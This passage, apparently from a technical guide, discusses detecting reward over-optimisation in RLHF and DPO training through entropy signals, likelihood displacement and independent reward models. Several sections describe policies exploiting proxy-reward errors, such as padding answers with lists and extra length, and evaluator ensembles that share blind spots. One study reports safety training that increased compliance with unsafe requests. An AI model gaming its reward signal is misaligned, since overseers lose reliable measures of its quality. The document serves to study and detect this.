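### Two warning signs in the next-token probabilities

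Shi and colleagues looked for signs that the likelihood of preferred responses had fallen too far. They proposed two, both based on the ten likeliest next tokens. One is a reversal in top-k entropy, which rises early in training and then starts to fall. The other is a shrinking top-k mass. A simplified example with the top three tokens shows the difference:

| Stage | Token from the preferred response | Other two tokens | Top-3 mass | Top-3 entropy (bits) |
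|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Moderate training | 0.35 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.57 |
| Entropy reversal | 0.05 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Shrinking mass | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.58 |

At the start, the policy strongly favours the token from the preferred response. Moderate training lowers that token's probability and makes the alternatives more likely, which raises the entropy. If training continues to lower it, one of the alternatives can become dominant, and the entropy falls again. In the last row no token becomes dominant, but the probability of choosing a token outside the top three has risen from 5% to 30%. The entropy would not show this problem, because the top three are almost equally likely.

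The entropies in the table use probabilities divided by the top-3 mass so that they sum to one. Without this step, lost mass can look like an entropy reversal. The original probabilities in the last row give 1.46 bits, compared with 1.56 for moderate training, even though the top three probabilities have become no less even. The scale also matters when copying a threshold. Ten equally likely tokens have an entropy of 3.32 bits, but Shi and colleagues describe the maximum as 1, which requires dividing by 3.32.

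Entropy reversed direction in the DPO and IPO runs, often at the same point that win probability peaked. In some of these runs with the 35-billion-parameter model on the private dataset, entropy dropped clearly after 500 updates while win probability declined. With the smaller model on that dataset, win probability improved when entropy began to rise again.

Hinge behaved differently on UltraFeedback. The smaller model's entropy kept increasing, but its top-10 mass shrank as its answers got worse. The researchers link this pattern to answers that switch unexpectedly between languages. Top-10 mass didn't shrink in any run on the private dataset, including the Hinge runs, so the evidence for this sign of over-optimisation is much weaker.

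The paper calls both signs reliable and suggests stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold. It doesn't report how often the turning points coincided, how many false alarms there were, or whether stopping on this basis would have led to a better checkpoint. It also identifies the signs from the same kinds of curves it uses as evidence for them. A reversal takes several measurements to confirm, and the win rate may already be falling by then. A reversal is a good reason to generate answers and compare recent checkpoints, but it is too uncertain to justify ending a run by itself.

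### Evidence from later runs

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of top-k mass. It compared 17 training runs of Llama 2 on UltraFeedback, with different losses and settings. Two public reward models compared each trained model's answers with the base model's on 300 held-out prompts. Runs that kept more probability on the base model's ten most likely tokens tended to have higher win rates, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.87 for the two reward models. Runs that ranked held-out responses more accurately tended to have lower win rates, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.79.

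Their version of top-k mass tracks the ten tokens that were most likely before training, whereas Shi and colleagues found the ten most likely tokens again at each checkpoint. The difference matters if a policy starts repeating a single token, as some of these runs did. The mass on the policy's current top ten tokens would then be close to 1 and look normal, while the mass on the base model's top ten would be close to zero. The team can compute both from the same forward pass once it has stored the base model's top ten tokens for each position, so logging both is easy.

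The experiment may also help explain why the losses in the Command R study showed different signs. Li and colleagues calculated how far apart each loss pushes the two responses before its effect becomes negligible. DPO at β = 0.1 stops at about 0.3 nats per token, because it sums the difference over the whole response. SimPO, a related method that uses per-token averages and no reference model, stops at about 2.4. The ranking loss that caused repetition in these runs stops at about 42. In the Command R study, DPO and IPO used sums, while Hinge used averages and stopped at a difference of 1 nat per token. The shrinking mass may therefore have come from averaging rather than from the shape of the Hinge loss.

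The correlations compare finished runs, and most settings had only one random seed. They show that a run with little remaining probability mass is likely to be bad, but not whether a fall in mass during a run would identify its best checkpoint. The untrained base model is also an easy opponent, so win rates against it could hide a decline that a stronger comparison model would reveal. DPO won 68% of comparisons with the base model after the normal amount of training and 66% after three times as much.

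Another set of runs started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model and used SimPO with its developers' recommended settings. After the normal amount of training, the two reward models scored the policy's answers higher than the starting model's on 63% to 65% of prompts. After three times as much training, this fell to 33% to 34%. The share of repetitive or nearly empty answers also fell, from 1.3% to zero, so it gave no sign of the problem. But the starting model's average negative log-probability for the policy's answers rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token. This measure needs samples from the policy, but a team that estimates KL from the policy's own answers already has it, because the estimate uses the reference model's log-probability for every answer.

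## What log-probabilities can miss

When a known response loses probability during training, other responses to the same prompt gain it, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. The known response's log-probability shows how much it lost but not which responses gained, and whether the policy has become worse depends on which ones did.

The two logged responses in a pair also hold almost none of the probability for their prompt, before or after training, so nearly everything the policy writes is outside the log. A response with a log-probability of −100, for example, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Logging the pair is useful only if similar responses gain and lose probability along with it.

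### Two policies with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues give a very small example. One prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory pairs. In one pair response 1 beats response 2, and in the other response 2 beats response 1. If the reference model gives these two responses equal probability, the average DPO loss is

½ [−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)],

where m is the implicit reward of response 1 minus that of response 2. The loss is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 0.693. Any policy that gives responses 1 and 2 equal probability reaches this minimum, whatever probability it gives to response 3. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore has the lowest possible loss, and so, as a limiting case, does (0, 0, 1), which always gives a response that nobody compared with anything.

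If the second policy is (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), responses 1 and 2 each have a log-probability of −6.9, compared with −0.7 under the first policy. This difference is a reason to look more closely, but response 3 could be nonsense or a better answer than the other two.

The problem can occur even without contradictory labels. With the single pair "1 beats 2", the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives to 1 and 2. The policies (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.009, 0.001, 0.99) both have a ratio of 9, so they have the same loss. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training moves probability outside the data, using a small recurrent network and a toy task with three choices at each step and one preference between two sequences. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the network gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the two sequences in the data became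 less likely.

This freedom may explain why training loss and ranking accuracy barely track win rate among models of the same size. Two checkpoints trained on preferences could both rank 70% of held-out pairs correctly and still write very different answers. The loss for imitating text is more informative, because it falls only if that text becomes more likely.

### Where the lost probability goes

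*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the preference loss improves. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability, such as paraphrases of the preferred ones, are about as good, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

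| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "yeah" and variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
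| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and variants of "sure" |

The variants differ only in capitals or a leading space, so a user would hardly notice the change. In the largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, the probability moved to harmless variants like these. In the smallest, from 0.65 to 0.44, some of it moved to the opposite answer, so an alarm based on the size of the fall would have missed this harmful change while stopping the harmless run.

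Razin and colleagues trace this to how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a list of numbers, its output vector, which the model multiplies by its internal representation of the text so far to get the token's score. Training on a pair of single tokens pushes that representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Other tokens gain most if their vectors point in that direction.

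Suppose the output vectors are two-dimensional, with (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), which points towards "Yes" because "Never" is a more emphatic "No". If the three words start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, a small push in that direction changes their log-probabilities in proportion to −0.35, −1.35 and +3.65. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but both have lost probability to "Yes". The calculation leaves out changes to the output vectors, which training also adjusts.

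Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training with many examples or long responses, or the initial fine-tuning. These runs used one prompt and one-word responses, and the researchers found similar results without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO. The factors suggested in earlier papers may make displacement worse, but it can happen without them.

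### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The researchers then tested for the same effect in safety training. They had two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers used DPO to train on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

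Training was meant only to increase refusals, but it reduced them. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates fell similarly on the test prompts. The DPO loss improved throughout, so a team watching only the loss would have thought the safety training was working.

The models already refused most unsafe requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers in the training pair were refusals. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", because it lowers the probability of one refusal to favour a slightly different one. Some of the lost probability went to answers that complied with the request.

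### Finding the pairs responsible

Razin and colleagues derived a score for predicting which pairs will cause displacement. Let H_p be the sum of the model's internal representations (its hidden embeddings) across the preferred response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H_p·H_r − |H_p|².

This has the same form as the gradient condition for a fall in the preferred response's log-probability, with embeddings in place of gradients. If H_p has length 10, H_r has length 12 and the cosine between them is 0.9, the score is 108 − 100 = 8. With a cosine of 0.5, it is −40. Higher scores mean the responses are more similar and predict a larger fall. The derivation replaces several model-dependent coefficients with 1, so the score is better for ranking pairs than for predicting from its sign whether the log-probability will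 fall. Calculating it takes one forward pass over the dataset.

To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and took five groups of 512, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a separate model on each group and measured how the log-probability of its preferred responses changed. For every model they tried, this log-probability fell further in the groups with higher scores and rose in the low-scoring groups. Two other similarity measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and a comparison of only the final embeddings, failed to identify the harmful pairs. The researchers measured log-probabilities on the pairs they had trained on, so they can't tell from this test whether the policy's answers get worse.

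For the refusal data, they divided the terms by response length, because the original score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on this small set raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. It raised them more than training on all the data with an added term that rewards high likelihood for preferred responses. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

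The pairs with low scores tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so some of filtering's benefit may come from choosing pairs whose answers clearly differ. A team could do that from the labels alone. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction following, and they don't claim that displacement is usually catastrophic. DPO has improved many models, so much of the displacement in ordinary training is probably harmless.

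### What other studies add

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different account of where the probability goes. They call it the squeezing effect: lowering the probability of an unlikely output mainly benefits the output that was already most likely. A single prediction with four possible tokens is enough to show it. One gradient step against the last token raises the raw score of each other token in proportion to that token's own probability:

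| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Change in raw score | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| After | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability could fall by at most 0.010, yet token A's rose by 0.103. Most of that gain came from tokens B and C, which were not training targets. If token B were part of the preferred response, training would have to offset this loss before token B's probability could rise.

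The squeeze is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely. This is common when another model or a person wrote the responses, and less common when the policy wrote them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 work that extends this analysis, adds that the squeeze grows stronger late in DPO training because the rejected responses keep getting less likely.

Mouiche and Bahi measured the effect on their Pythia model. DPO lowered the log-probability of both responses in each pair, while the most likely outputs gained 5.85 nats and unrelated responses lost 27.55. IPO and their own method reached the same margin, but unrelated responses lost 7.82 nats under IPO and only 1.42 under theirs. Neither the margin nor the loss captures these differences. Ren and Sutherland had suggested extending the fine-tuning stage before DPO as a cure, but in this experiment the preferred responses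 lost slightly more probability with that change than without it.

An undesirable output can also become more likely while the log-probability of preferred responses rises. *Stable Preference Optimization* reports that, during DPO, a third output with a high initial probability became more likely alongside the preferred responses.

There is also evidence that displacement can be harmless. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single training step also made reworded versions of preferred responses more likely, with almost no effect on unrelated responses. The paper suggests that this can contribute to displacement, since paraphrases compete with the original wording for probability. Log-probability could plausibly fall this way without answers getting worse, though one step is a much weaker test than a full run.

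Researchers now broadly agree that displacement occurs (Pipano and colleagues cite eleven papers on it), but they disagree about how much it matters. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) treats a fall in the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses as a shift towards responses outside the data. This is true because probabilities sum to one, but the responses outside the data include every good answer that the dataset lacks. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates rose at first while preferred responses were losing probability, so preventing every fall could also prevent improvement.

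### Why thresholds don't transfer

A log-probability limit taken from one run is unreliable in another if the data, model or method has changed.

A limit on the fall in an answer's total log-probability allows a smaller average fall per token in a long answer than in a short one. A limit on the average fall avoids this but depends on the tokeniser. An answer with a total log-probability of −120 averages −1.20 per token if the tokeniser splits it into 100 tokens and −0.96 if it splits it into 125, although the answer is equally likely in both cases.

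Even with the same model, loss and dataset, the choice of training pairs can change whether preferred responses become more or less likely. In the CHES experiment, training on one group of 512 UltraFeedback pairs made them more likely, while training on another made them much less likely. A log-probability threshold set using either group would have been useless for the other.

In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses to learn from. As its style changes, the fixed held-out responses become steadily less typical of what it writes. For example, a policy that learns to add a useful closing paragraph will become less likely to stop where an older response stopped. If the probability of stopping there falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the old response's log-probability drops by 6.2 nats, even if every other token is as likely as before. Replacing the held-out responses with fresh ones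 makes them typical again, but it makes the curve discontinuous because the new values describe different text.

### Less variety with better answers

Entropy has a similar limitation, because it doesn't depend on what the responses say. If a policy spreads its probability equally over three good summaries, its entropy is 1.58 bits. If it then gives one of them 98% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.16 bits, but the user still gets a good summary. The entropy would fall by the same amount if the favoured summary were false.

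In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that the variety of a model's outputs can fall while their quality improves. They compared a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on example summaries with one trained further by RLHF, using PPO and a KL penalty of 0.05. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. The RLHF model did better both on Reddit posts like those in its training data and on news articles, which it had never been trained to summarise.

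The researchers measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike, both in their word sequences and in their meaning as measured by sentence embeddings. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but by less. A third measure, which counted how often sentences contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

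A stronger KL penalty lowered both the win rate and the variety among summaries of the same post, although it should have kept the policy closer to the more varied starting model. The researchers also found no meaningful difference in variety between models trained to follow instructions, possibly because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

The study compared finished models and measured variety in generated text rather than next-token entropy, so it doesn't rule out the entropy reversal that Shi and colleagues proposed as a warning sign during a training run. It does show that a policy can become much less varied and still write better summaries, so a fall in entropy alone is not evidence of over-optimisation. For a tool that writes stories or suggests ideas, the lost variety could itself be a fault, in which case the team should measure it directly.

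### Reading what gained probability

The remedy is to sample answers from the policy and read them. The team has the reference model and the current checkpoint answer the same held-out prompts, then computes each answer's log-ratio, as in the KL estimate. An answer with a positive log-ratio has gained probability since training began. The team sorts the checkpoint's answers by log-ratio to find the biggest gains, and the reference model's answers to find the biggest losses. Long answers tend to have more extreme values, so it helps to sort by the average per token as well. It also helps to read a few answers chosen at random.

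Large shifts can be detected with few samples. With 50 independent answers from each model, a fall in refusals from 74.4% to 33.4% would be about 4.5 standard errors. The team can measure this by counting refusals, but it has to know in advance that they are worth counting. Reading the answers can also reveal changes that nobody thought to count, such as answers that switch language or invent sources.

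Between full samples, the team can run a check that takes less compute by listing the tokens that gained probability at the position where a preferred response lost the most. In the "No over Never" runs, this list would have shown "Yes" immediately. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) takes a similar approach to reinforcement learning. It tracks how probability moves among the most likely tokens, because entropy is averaged over the whole vocabulary and can hide those movements. A single token may not reveal much in a longer response, so the team can insert the token that gained probability and let the policy finish the answer from there.

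The fall in log-probability is harmless if the answers that became more likely are rewordings of the old ones. But if those answers comply with requests that the model used to refuse, the team should return to an earlier checkpoint, even if the loss is still improving.

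## Adding a reward model that took no part in training

An independent reward model can score thousands of answers at each checkpoint, while a team can read only a few dozen. If the proxy reward keeps climbing while the independent score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the proxy.

### What a graded score adds to a win rate

A win rate records which answer is better and discards by how much. Suppose a reward model compares two policies' answers with the starting model's:

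| | Wins | Losses | Win rate | Average difference | Expected human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60%, each by 1.0 | 40%, each by 0.5 | 60% | +0.4 | 59% |
| Policy B | 60%, each by 1.0 | 40%, each by 3.0 | 60% | −0.6 | 46% |

The last column is the average of the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for each difference. Policy A's losses are narrow and people would often reverse them, while people would agree with about 95% of policy B's losses. If the scores are right, policy B is worse than the model it started from, even though the two policies have the same win rate.

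Graded scores also contain less noise. If the differences follow a normal distribution centred near zero, counting wins requires about 1.6 times as many prompts as averaging the differences. A few extreme scores can dominate an average, so it helps to plot the median and the lowest 5% of scores as well.

Scoring takes one forward pass per answer, so ten checkpoints with 1,000 answers each need only 10,000 passes. The team can reuse the answers it already generated for the win rate and the KL estimate. The reward model scores each answer separately, so position bias can't arise.

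### Reading the gap from the proxy reward

Bai, Jones and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained separate reward models on each half (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They optimised policies against models from one half, then scored those policies with models from the other. In every run the two scores agreed closely at first and then diverged, with the lower score coming from the model not used to train the policy. Larger reward models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were harder to exploit.

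A survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), takes the size of this gap as the degree of over-optimisation. That is too simple, because random error in the proxy widens the gap even while the policy is improving. The direction of the independent score matters more, as in this invented run:

| Checkpoint | Proxy gain | Independent gain | Gap | Independent gain per unit of proxy gain since the last checkpoint |
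|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | −0.3 |

The gap (proxy score minus independent score) triples between the first two checkpoints, but the policy is still improving. Measured by the independent score, over-optimisation starts after checkpoint 2. The gap is most useful for individual answers. Sorting them from largest gap to smallest puts the most likely exploits at the top, and reading the first 20 quickly shows what the policy has learned to do.

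### Setting up the independent model

The team should reserve data for the independent model before it trains the proxy. Reserving half the pairs lowers the safe KL budget by only about 0.7 nats if the dataset is large, according to the theoretical estimate described earlier. A public reward model is an alternative if its developers didn't train it on the same pairs. In either case, it is better if the independent model and the proxy have different base models.

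A reward model's accuracy on old pairs of answers is weak evidence of how well it can score a policy that has since changed. One reward model trained by Bai and colleagues picked the preferred answer in 74% of held-out pairs from their early models. Its accuracy fell to 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had selected as the best of several, and to 67% on answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good answers apart.

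*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a suitable check. The researchers had trained a reward model on responses from several other language models. They had people label pairs of responses from the model they wanted to improve, and counted how often the reward model agreed. With 400 such pairs, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a reward model that is little better than chance. The team should repeat the check whenever the policy's style changes noticeably.

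The two scores also need a common scale. Rewards have no natural zero, and the zero can even differ from prompt to prompt. Subtracting the score of a starting-model answer to the same prompt removes that difference:

gain = average of [r(x, policy's answer) − r(x, starting model's answer)] / s.

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between two starting-model answers to the same prompt, computed separately for each reward model. Suppose the proxy's average score rises by 3.2 and the independent model's by 0.9, a raw gap of 2.3. If s is 2.0 for the proxy and 0.6 for the independent model, dividing by s gives gains of 1.6 and 1.5, and the gap shrinks to 0.1.

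Both values of s must stay fixed for the whole run, because rescaling the scores to an average of zero at every checkpoint would erase the gap the team is looking for. A noisier model has a larger s and so shows smaller gains, so a small, steady gap early in training is no cause for concern.

Separate curves for different kinds of request are worth plotting. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found policies that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Scores by type of prompt indicated that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness, which a single average would have hidden.

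### Direct alignment algorithms

A DPO run has no proxy reward to compare with the independent score. The closest equivalent is the margin between preferred and rejected responses, which the loss rewards. *RePO* (2025) introduces a direct alignment algorithm that stops training on a pair once its margin exceeds a threshold. The paper plots GPT-4 win rates against the average margin, instead of gold reward against KL, and reports that Gao and colleagues' formula fits well.

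The margin can keep improving after quality has peaked. *SimPO* (2024) trained models with increasingly large target margins. Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose with the target, but win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. This comparison is between finished runs with different settings, but the same pattern within a run would be a warning. A team can plot the held-out margin and the independent score on separate axes and look for the point where the margin keeps rising but the score starts to fall. Subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, because the margin is measured on old responses and the independent score on new ones.

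To measure the gap in comparable units, the team can train an ordinary reward model on the pairs that DPO used and use it as a stand-in for the proxy. It will probably learn many of the same misleading patterns, such as a preference for long answers. If its scores for the policy's answers rise while the independent scores don't, the training data are a likely cause. A small gap is much weaker evidence against over-optimisation, because DPO never optimised the policy against the stand-in, and the policy may exploit errors that the stand-in doesn't have.

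### How independent the evaluator really is

A reward model that took no part in training can still make the same errors as the proxy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this with T5, an open Google language model. They pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. For the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

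The reward models no longer agreed reliably on optimised answers. When two reward models came from different pretraining runs, they chose different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. Reward models also rated the chosen answers higher if they shared a pretraining run with the model that chose them. An evaluator that differs from the proxy only in its fine-tuning seed will therefore miss some of the exploitation. Bai and colleagues used different data for their two sets of reward models, but the base models had the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this overlap may have made the gap look too small.

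Sharing the preference data causes a similar problem. The researchers evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences as the proxies, and with a prompted PaLM 2 model that had never seen those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more over-optimisation than the T5 one, with win rates falling as KL grew. Judges have biases too, so this result doesn't prove that PaLM 2 was right in every case, but it is a good reason to keep the judged win rate on the plot beside the independent reward.

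One possible remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Ensembles worked better than single reward models as training signals. When the largest proxies selected the best of several summaries, the T5 evaluator rated the selected summary better than the starting model's 85.3% of the time for a single proxy, 87.3% for five proxies with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for five with different pretraining seeds.

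But all the members shared some errors, and policies exploited them. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained them. Summaries doubled in length and included longer passages copied from the original post. Training for factual consistency instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave these outputs high scores, so checking whether the members agreed would not have revealed the problem.

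Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why with a standard formula. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. A group of four models from three families was worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be somewhat pessimistic, because the researchers measured the errors against another reward model, and that model's own noise looks like an error shared by all the others. They also cite Kohli (2026), who found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

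The paper proves that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose three reward models each give an answer a score of 2. They would give the same scores whether its true quality was 2 or it was 0 and each model overrated it by 2. Disagreement between models exposes only the errors that differ between them. Detecting a shared error requires a measure of quality from outside the group, and another learned model is a risky choice. When the researchers tried two held-out evaluators from different model families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Before relying on one independent reward model, a team should check whether a different one puts the peak in the same place.

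### Using answers that a program can check

For mathematics and coding problems, a program can check the policy's answers against known solutions or tests. With a few hundred such problems, the team can plot accuracy beside the two reward curves.

The team can test the independent reward model on the same problems as a judge. At each checkpoint, it averages the reward model's scores separately for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose accuracy stays at 50% throughout. Early in training, correct answers score 1.2 and incorrect ones 0.2, for an overall average of 0.7. Later the scores are 1.3 and 1.1, and the overall average is 1.2. The average has risen mostly because incorrect answers now score almost as high as correct ones, even though the policy is no more accurate.

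Afrin and Shihab used exact checking to measure how well reward models select answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each school maths problem, and the researchers tried all 31 combinations of five reward models. On 120 test problems, averaging the scores of all five selected a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with about 37% for perfect selection. Using all five instead of one improved the result by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and no more complex way of combining them was reliably better than the plain average. The experiment covered one task and a language model that got only 3% of its answers right, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

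The problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the policy. In another of the paper's tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every programming problem in the set, so the check couldn't distinguish between its answers. Problems that the policy solves between a fifth and four-fifths of the time leave room for its accuracy to rise or fall. Even then, accuracy in mathematics can stay level while advice or summaries get worse, so this check can't replace an evaluation of open-ended answers.

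### When the team retrains the proxy

Many developers repeat the cycle by collecting preferences on the latest policy's answers, training a new reward model, and optimising again. This should shrink the gap, because the new reward model has learned from the kind of text that exposed the old one's errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. Most configurations were run with eight random seeds.

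The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, and it narrowed most when each new proxy was trained on the preferences from all rounds so far. Beyond about 200 nats of KL, gold reward collapsed to negative values in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. When runs continued from the latest policy, a policy that had over-optimised often failed to recover, even though the proxy had improved. A smaller gap after retraining is therefore evidence of a better proxy, but only the independent score can show whether the policy has recovered. The team should recalculate s for each new proxy and keep the independent model unchanged across rounds.

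In a real run, the gap may not close as far as it did here. The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so training on more labels brought the proxy's scores closer to the evaluator's. An independent reward model trained on other people's preferences can still score responses differently from a proxy that fits its own labels perfectly.

Wolf and colleagues also found a problem that the averages didn't capture. They rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and variance and measured how much the shapes of the two distributions differed. In every round, the difference shrank at first during training, then grew again at high KL. Averages can miss such a difference. If the proxy gives every answer a gain of 1.0, while the independent model gives 90% of them 1.5 and the rest −3.5, both averages are 1.0, even though one answer in ten has become much worse. Comparing histograms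 of the two scores at a few checkpoints would reveal the difference.

### Why benchmark accuracy is a weak guide

The top reward model on a public benchmark may not be the best choice, because these benchmarks rank models by how often they pick the better of two answers. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this problem objective mismatch. Developers train a reward model to agree with labels on a fixed set of pairs, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and then evaluate the policy by a third measure. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. Lambert and Calandra add that reward models often reach only 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out pairs.

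*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) likewise reports that existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of optimised policies. It suggests that benchmark designers consider how much over-optimisation a reward model allows, but not make that their only goal.

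The most direct test used human votes. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models choose among answers to 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's choices. They collected 12,190 votes on the results through Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models. Four of the nine copies, including the one trained on the choices of a 340-billion-parameter reward model, did no better than the original Llama model. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced a clearly better policy than the 20-billion-parameter one, although the larger model was more accurate on questions with verified answers.

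In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), accuracy on individual human preferences predicted the votes better than the other measures the researchers compared. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt, probably because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is poor. With only nine models, the 95% interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest of several correlations they calculated. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models had almost no correlation with the votes. The paper also reports that scores on an older benchmark, RewardBench, correlated negatively with the votes among the top models.

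*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Across 113 reward models, a model's score on the benchmark strongly predicted how well it selected the best of several answers. The score was not enough to predict results in reinforcement learning, which also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. *RewardBench 2* also cites a finding that training is affected by the spread of a reward model's scores as well as by its accuracy.

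All these studies test how well a reward model works for training, which is different from how well it evaluates checkpoints. A reward model that gives nearly equal scores to a policy's answers may be a weak training signal but still rank the checkpoints correctly. Frick and colleagues suggest that the ability to rank whole models, which did not help predict their training results, may matter more for evaluation. None of the benchmarks tests whether a reward model can find the peak within a single run.

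Benchmarks are still useful for shortlisting evaluators, particularly if they include verified answers. On the difficult prompts in Preference Proxy Evaluations, NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours longer responses, matched human preferences 59.8% of the time, more often than the reward model with 340 billion parameters. On verified answers it was right only 46% of the time, which is below chance. An evaluator with the same bias could pass a test based on human preferences alone and then miss the most common kind of over-optimisation.

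The team can test the shortlisted models on answers from its own early and late checkpoints, using human labels or verified solutions to determine which answers are better. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, adding responses to each prompt made such a test more informative than adding prompts. The best choice is the model whose lowest category score is highest, provided that it shares neither data nor a base model with the proxy.

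## Adding human evaluation

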